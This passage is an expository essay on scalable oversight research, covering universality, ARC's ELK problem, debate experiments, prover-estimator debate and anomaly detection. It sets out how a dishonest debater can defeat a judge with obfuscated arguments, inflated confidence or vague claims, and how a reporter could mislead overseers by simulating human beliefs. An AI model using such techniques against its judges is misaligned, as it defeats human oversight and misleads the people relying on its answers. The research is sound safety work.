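For example, suppose the predictor is a simulation of physics that takes 5,000 bits to write down and a million billion steps to run. A rule for finding people in it takes 100,000 bits, twenty times as many, but only a million steps, a billionth as many. If only computing counts as hard work, as in the example of a chess engine that evaluates positions for a random player, the rule is a reasonable ascription procedure and the overseer has to match its results. But if supplying a lot of information also counts, the rule may be unreasonable, and the overseer could be universal without knowing anything about the people.

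*Towards formalizing universality* doesn't settle this, since Christiano only assumed an answer for his simulation of Alice and Bob.

Long translations are suspect because a reporter can easily invent whatever structure people are looking for if the translation is complex enough. Universality avoids this through its rule against hard work, but that rule might also exclude some correct translations. ELK instead relies on signs that the predictor really does track the diamond, and these signs don't limit the translation's length. Neither problem therefore simply contains the other. A universal overseer that uses little compute would have much information that a narrow reporter leaves out, but it might not have to answer some of the plain questions that a reporter must answer in ELK.

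### Is the right translation the simplest?

Christiano became less optimistic about long translations between 2019 and 2021. He had hoped that the right bridge between a program's numbers and the world would also give the simplest explanation of the program's success. In *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, he considered a case where the simplest translation is wrong. That translation uses the AI's model to generate a video, then works out which states of the human model could have produced it, so a misleading video leads to a misleading result. This later view gets support from ARC's argument that direct translation can keep getting longer while a human simulator stays the same length.

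The argument doesn't quite refute the earlier hope, because the two involve different choices. In the 2019 version, a reasoner chose between explanations of why a program predicted well, whereas training a reporter selects a rule for answering questions. "Say what a person watching the video would believe" may be the shorter rule, but it would not satisfy the reasoner because it doesn't explain why the predictor gets the video right. Ordinary training doesn't require that explanation, since it rewards a reporter only for its answers.

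Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to reward explanation as well, including the penalty on reporters that would work well with many different predictors. They justified this penalty by arguing that a correct translation could do "double duty". If you know how people think about diamonds and learn which parts of the predictor represent diamonds, you also learn something about how those parts must behave. The translation therefore helps describe the predictor. A human simulator helps much less, because it uses only the predictor's videos and actions. The idea resembles Christiano's "2-for-1" explanation of the stock market table.

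Some invented numbers show when this helps. Suppose the direct translator takes 30,000 bits to describe and the human simulator takes 10,000. If the predictor takes 50,000 bits and the translation saves 25,000 of them, the predictor and translator together take 55,000 bits. The predictor and simulator take 60,000, so the honest pair is simpler. But a predictor based on a few laws of physics might take only 5,000 bits, and the translation can't save more than that. The predictor and translator would then take at least 30,000 bits, while the predictor and simulator would take 15,000.

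The approach that probably excited ARC most was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. In one version, people consider the hypothesis that the predictor and the human are reasoning about the same reality and that the reporter matches up the right parts. They ask how much more likely they would be to find a given reason for the consistency if this were true than if the reporter had been picked at random. If the ratio is large enough to outweigh the hypothesis's initial improbability, they accept it. A human simulator's answers are also consistent, but largely because it searches for a consistent story, so their consistency would be weak evidence of honesty. Christiano and colleagues admitted that the proposal was vague and that they had no good account of what a "reason" is.

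## How tractable has each problem proved?

Debate was one of the overseers that Christiano hoped could be universal, and researchers could test it with people before AI systems were good enough to take part. *Debate update*, published in December 2020 by Christiano and the alignment researcher Elizabeth Barnes, described a series of such experiments. Barnes and her colleagues had people argue for opposite answers to physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string. They hired judges online and kept those who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges could follow an argument but would struggle to solve the problems themselves.

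In each round, the debaters supported their answers with several smaller claims, and the next round was about one of those claims. The team found various ways a dishonest debater could win and changed the rules to prevent each one. For example, a debater could make a vague statement early on and later choose whichever meaning was convenient, so the team let the opponent question one of that debater's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that statement. Debaters could also gain by overstating their confidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% looks better than an honest opponent 98 times out of 100. The team changed the scoring so that the penalty in the other two cases outweighed those small gains.

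They found no fix for obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose, for example, that both debaters can tell from the style that the fiction machine's story is a copy, but neither knows which book in the library is the source. The dishonest debater claims that the source isn't on the first shelf, isn't on the second, and so on through a thousand shelves. Only one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows that one is false but can't say which, and has one chance in a thousand of exposing it by picking a shelf at random.

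Barnes and Christiano found that people could build arguments like this for all the physics questions they were studying. The debater looks for a smaller claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They then argue that this claim is true and that it implies their answer, and defend both steps in the same way. After many repetitions, they either are defending something true or have collected enough false claims to support almost anything.

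The method also works in formal logic, where "P ⇒ F" means "P implies F" and is false only if P is true and F is false. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement P that has a 50% chance of being true, then claims both P and P ⇒ F. They support the first claim with a similar statement Q and the second with another, R. This gives four claims:

| | Q ⇒ P | (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P | R ⇒ (P ⇒ F) | (R ⇒ (P ⇒ F)) ⇒ (P ⇒ F) |
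|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and R are true | True | True | **False** | True |
| P is true, R is false | True | True | True | **False** |
| P is false, Q is true | **False** | True | True | True |
| P and Q are false | True | **False** | True | True |

Exactly one claim is false in every case, and a debater who knows nothing about P, Q and R can only guess which. Each further round doubles the number of claims. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and still only one is false, so a judge who checks one at random will find it true 99.9% of the time.

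A judge cannot reliably recognise obfuscated arguments by their length, because honest arguments can be long too. One honest argument in the experiments had about 30 claims before it was half finished. A mistake in any of many claims could have ruined it, and the two debaters' probabilities for its final claims never differed by more than about four percentage points. The dishonest debater could therefore say that it probably had a flaw somewhere, just as an honest debater would say of an obfuscated argument.

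Barnes and Christiano's evidence is that capable people got stuck trying to find the flaws, which does not prove that everyone would. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find them.

### Is debate universal, then?

The debate team's aim was close to universality. They wanted a way to learn anything a machine-learning model knows, and referred readers to ascription universality for what "knows" might mean.

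Debate can fall short of this aim when arguments are obfuscated. Suppose both debaters give the story a 1% chance of being original, but the judge can't settle the argument and says 50%. An observer who learned what the debaters believed, and how they came to believe it, would say something close to 1%, so the judge's beliefs don't dominate the debaters' beliefs. The judge could ask both debaters what they believe, but the dishonest one is rewarded for hiding it. Getting a truthful answer from that debater is the ELK problem.

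This counts against Christiano's practical overseers more than his idealised ones, because a debater with perfect search would find what it needed at once. The original theory of debate assumed debaters of this kind. It showed that they could convince a judge with limited time of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with limited debaters, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, roughly those with a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full.

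Christiano had already thought in 2019 that none of his practical overseers was plausibly universal without additional mechanisms. The experiments gave him a specific reason for this view, but they did not rule out that some mechanism could help. Amplification has a similar weakness, because a human may break a question into parts that the assistants can't answer, and telling the resulting tree from a good one can require going through all of it.

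Debate might not be enough even if judges had unlimited patience with long arguments. Barnes and Christiano worked with the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning in steps and by generalising from data, and debate checks only the first. A physicist may be right to be 90% sure of an answer from intuition built over years of experience, yet have no argument that a layperson could check step by step. For this kind of knowledge, Barnes and Christiano looked to methods like imitative generalization.

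### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

One response was to make debaters write out their complete arguments. The opponent then points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. This takes the judge very little time, but the complete argument may be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, models the difficulty as a difference between steps the AI can check and steps a human can check.

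Suppose an AI solves a problem in a thousand steps, and each step takes a thousand more to explain to a human, so the full explanation has a million steps. If the opponent can identify which of the AI's steps is wrong, the debater only has to explain that one, and the solution and explanation together have two thousand steps. Otherwise, the debate may have to cover all million.

The 2024 post suggests letting the opponent test whether the debater can solve problems of the kind they claim to have solved. For example, if a debater claims to have checked a range of numbers for factors of RSA-2048, the opponent could multiply two large primes and ask the debater to find them. The opponent would know the answer without searching. According to the post, this idea works in some cases and fails in others.

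Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a different solution, in which the honest side can win without finding the flaw. One AI, the prover, answers a question and argues for its answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely things are:

1. The estimator gives a probability for the claim under discussion.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few smaller ones.
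3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover gains if the new probabilities show an error in the direction it named, and loses if they show the opposite.
5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats. A human judges the final claim.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes increase each round so that an honest prover can recover its earlier losses if it eventually catches the estimator in a large error.

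Suppose the library has ten shelves and a dishonest prover claims that the source is on none of them. The estimator assumes that the source is on exactly one shelf, with equal probability for each. It therefore assigns a 90% chance to each claim that the source isn't on a particular shelf, but no chance to the story being original. The prover can gain little from these estimates, because it doesn't know which shelf holds the source either. If it picks a shelf and divides it into ten boxes, the estimator assigns each box a 1% chance of containing the source. For most boxes, this estimate is wrong by only one percentage point.

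### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the number of levels in the debate, and let ρ measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in the smaller claims.

The first part, completeness, protects an honest prover. If the prover can answer every question that comes up and break the problem down in a way that keeps ρ low, its expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on almost all questions, whatever the estimator does.

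The second part, soundness, limits the reward a dishonest prover can earn. For any prover that answers a fraction *p* of the questions correctly, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to at most *p*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where η can be made arbitrarily small by giving the estimator enough computation. With ρ = 2 and *d* = 3, an honest prover can expect at least 0.0625, while a prover that is right 60% of the time gets at most 0.0375 plus η, so the reward favours correct answers.

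The estimator's computation grows quickly with *q*, the number of smaller claims in each round. The bound in the theorem includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two claims, about 33,000 for five, and more than a billion for the ten shelves in the library. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that *q* stays small.

The theorem also doesn't provide a practical way to find the estimator. The proof builds it by an imaginary training process that compares its probabilities with the true answers at each step, and nobody has those answers. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but engineers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one.

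The 2025 preprint defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected definition.

### Good arguments that the protocol rejects

Suppose the story is original, and an honest prover says that the source is on none of the ten shelves. A dishonest estimator can give the same reply as before, that the source is on one of the shelves, each equally likely. Its estimate for the story is completely wrong, but its estimate for each shelf is off by only ten percentage points. The honest prover has little to gain, and the protocol can't distinguish this argument from the obfuscated one, so it gives up on both. This is safe but loses a correct answer.

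The stability condition describes which arguments avoid this problem. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being changed, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. In the library example, changing each of the ten claims with probability 0.1 can change the conclusion every time, because one wrong shelf is enough to overturn it. So ρ is 10, the worst possible value for ten claims.

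Arguments from many pieces of evidence can do better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. The next table applies their reasoning to 99 studies:

| Studies in favour | Errors needed to overturn the majority | Chance that a random study in favour is one of them | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
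| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column is the number of studies in favour divided by the number of errors needed. With 66 studies in favour, a false conclusion requires many mistakes, and a few random checks will probably find one. With 50 in favour, a single mistake could reverse the result and would be hard to find.

A mathematical proof is like the last row, because one bad step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check for such claims. For other claims, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible. But someone has to know that the evidence is independent. If 66 studies all used the same faulty measuring device, one error would undermine them all. Brown-Cohen and Irving left open how often people can find independent evidence in practice, and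 whether stable arguments exist under weaker conditions.

Barnes replied to their post that the technical work impressed her but should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. The difficulty in those examples was always how to accept good arguments that look like obfuscated ones, because a judge could stay safe by rejecting both. She thought obfuscated arguments might turn out to be rare, or that someone might be able to design a protocol that recognises when debaters understand an argument well enough to locate any flaw. Irving agreed with her assessment.

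Barnes added that even such a protocol would not achieve "full ELK", because models may know things they cannot support with an argument that people can understand. It would not be universal either, because Christiano's definition covers knowledge with no argument behind it.

Irving also explained in the discussion that the two debaters need similar abilities. If the prover is a much stronger model, it may find arguments that the estimator can't defend against. The protocol therefore assumes that the estimator knows roughly what the prover knows. Two copies of one model can satisfy this assumption, but the human judge can still learn what the copies know only through the debate.

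### The limits of checking at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the estimator with a simpler opponent. After the prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, the prover loses if the opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive. Otherwise the opponent picks one of the smaller claims by a weighted random draw, and the debate moves on to that claim. With the 66 studies, the opponent draws a favourable study at random and has a 26% chance of choosing a bad one if the majority is wrong.

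The chance of reaching a flaw falls by a factor of about ρ at each level, so after *d* levels it is about 1/ρ^*d*. With three levels and ρ = 4, the chance is 1 in 64, so a few hundred debates will almost certainly expose a lie. If ρ is 50, the chance is 1 in 125,000. Checking every claim in a tree with 99 branches at each of three levels would take 970,299 checks.

This protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees. It works for each individual question, while the earlier theorem held only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas the earlier estimator had to adapt to a particular prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had believed an average-case analysis was necessary, but Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, showed that a different protocol could avoid it.

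They also proved that if debaters can use human judgement only as a black box, asking questions and getting answers, no protocol can find the flaw with substantially fewer than ρ^*d* questions. Handling more sensitive arguments with fewer questions would require some assumption about how human judgement works.

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano suspected that a judge could trust only arguments in which random checks would find any flaw, either because the argument was small or because a false conclusion would need many flaws. Li and colleagues later proved this for one model of debate. For unstable arguments, the result counts against Christiano's 2019 hope that an overseer would need only slightly more computation than the system it oversees. But it doesn't refute universality, because a debater that has learned regularities in human judgement isn't restricted to black-box questions, and Christiano's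 practical overseers could also examine the other system's weights and activations.

The judge's own time is a smaller obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge has to read no more than 23 bits of a debate about a computation that a circuit of a million logic gates can carry out. This count leaves out the work of finding the arguments that make those few bits decisive.

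### Can AI systems learn to debate honestly?

A theorem about the best strategy doesn't guarantee that training will find it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier theory for assuming that debaters already know how the judge decides. In their model, debaters must learn this one verdict at a time. For some problems, debaters who each try to win never learn the right answers, while those who cooperate to get useful verdicts from the judge make only a fixed number of mistakes.

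Errors by the judge can also do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary learning, where 100 wrong labels lead to roughly 100 extra mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. Lechner and colleagues show that in some debates each wrong verdict can cause many mistakes. If a problem would take 20 mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, 100 wrong verdicts can lead to on the order of 2,000 mistakes. Christiano's informed oversight also depended on the overseer's judgements being right.

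They also think the main advantage of future AI systems is more likely to be facts about the world that people haven't learned than the raw computation that most debate theory assumes. Such facts are the second kind of knowledge in Barnes and Christiano's account, and the kind ARC relied on when it argued that gradient descent may outpace human science.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models using prover-estimator debate. They had small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, debate answers to questions about long passages. Larger models took the place of the human judge. In the main experiment, which used the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed during training.

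Guan and Hou trace the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way training changes a model. They say their results do not refute the protocol, but also that the failure is structural and not just a result of the models' size. The experiment gives little evidence that the failure is structural. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it was given the passage. Models that can't yet play the game are weak evidence of what more capable ones would learn from it. The debates were also short, and Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments.

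Other experiments have been more encouraging about debate as a source of training rewards, but they leave open whether it would scale. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared oversight in four games. For a given skill gap between overseer and AI, debate had the highest success rate. But success fell in all four games as the AI became stronger, whereas a universal overseer would have to keep up with the AI.

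### ELK after 2021

When ARC published ELK, Christiano and colleagues saw little reason to think they were stuck. They believed many promising approaches were unexplored, and hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

ARC's contest in early 2022 brought in new proposals and counterexamples, but no accepted solution. ARC then turned to what it called heuristic arguments, building on an idea from its report, which was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent.

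A heuristic argument explains why something is probably true without proving it. It treats facts as independent unless they have a known connection, and the estimate changes when someone finds a new one. Twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, are an example. Around one million, about 1 number in 14 is prime. If a number and the number two above it were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about once in 190 cases. But if the first is an odd prime, the second is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and makes the estimate 1 in 95. Accounting for divisibility by three lowers the estimate to 1 in 127, and accounting for larger primes lowers it to about 1 in 145. This agrees well with actual counts, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

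ARC hoped to explain the behaviour of neural networks in a similar way, with arguments that use more and more of a network's structure. It mainly wanted to use these arguments to estimate the probability of very rare failures and for mechanistic anomaly detection, which raises an alarm when a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason.

In the SmartVault, researchers would start with scenes in which they are confident that nobody has tampered with the camera, and look for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in frame after frame. In these scenes, the explanation involves whatever the predictor uses to represent the diamond itself. They would then check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast in a new scene. If the predictor forecasts a diamond because a robber will put a picture in front of the lens, the forecast has a different explanation,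 and the owners can reject the plan.

This approach doesn't require anyone to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones. No reporter has to answer questions in words, so the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator never arises. But the owners learn less, because an alarm shows only that something is different about this scene, not that the diamond is gone.

The difference could also be harmless. The AI might protect the diamond with a device that it never used in the trusted scenes. The diamond would then be safe for a new reason, and a strict detector would raise an alarm. If the owners reject every such plan, they lose much of what made the AI useful, and their system may no longer match the unaligned benchmark. A more lenient detector would allow the new device but might also allow a new kind of tampering. Researchers need a way to decide which differences in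 explanation matter, and a method for finding explanations of very large networks. If tampering had gone unnoticed in the trusted scenes, the normal explanation would include it, and the detector would not flag it when it happened again.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Its formal version of ELK ignores limits on computing power, whereas ARC's problem concerns networks with limited computation and training methods that can examine how those networks work. An impossibility result for the idealised version applies to ARC's version only if it also holds under those conditions.

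### Testing elicitation on real models

Experimenters have instead looked for knowledge inside existing language models. EleutherAI's project page on ELK explains why. People usually find out what a model "thinks" by asking it. But a language model learns to continue text, and people often write false things, so the most likely continuation may not be true.

EleutherAI, an open research group, built on contrast-consistent search, an older method by Collin Burns and colleagues. The method searches inside the model for a feature that treats a statement and its opposite consistently. If the feature gives "the diamond is in the vault" a probability of 90%, it should give "the diamond is not in the vault" 10%. The search uses no human labels, so it can't learn to copy human errors from them.

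But consistency doesn't distinguish the two reporters in ARC's hard case. Suppose someone replaces the diamond with a perfect fake. A feature that tracks the diamond might give the two statements 2% and 98%, while a feature that tracks what a person watching the video would believe might give them 97% and 3%. Both pairs add up to 100%, so the search could find either feature.

Researchers could test whether a method reports what a model knows or only simulates a human's answer if they already know where the two differ. To set this up, they can hide facts from the people who label the data, or train a model to keep a secret they chose. These tests show whether a method works on the models and secrets that researchers have tried. In ARC's worst case, the predictor has learned something that no researcher knows, and translating it takes a much longer rule than simulating a human. A method could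 pass every test with a planted secret and still fail in that case, because researchers can only plant secrets that people already have words for.
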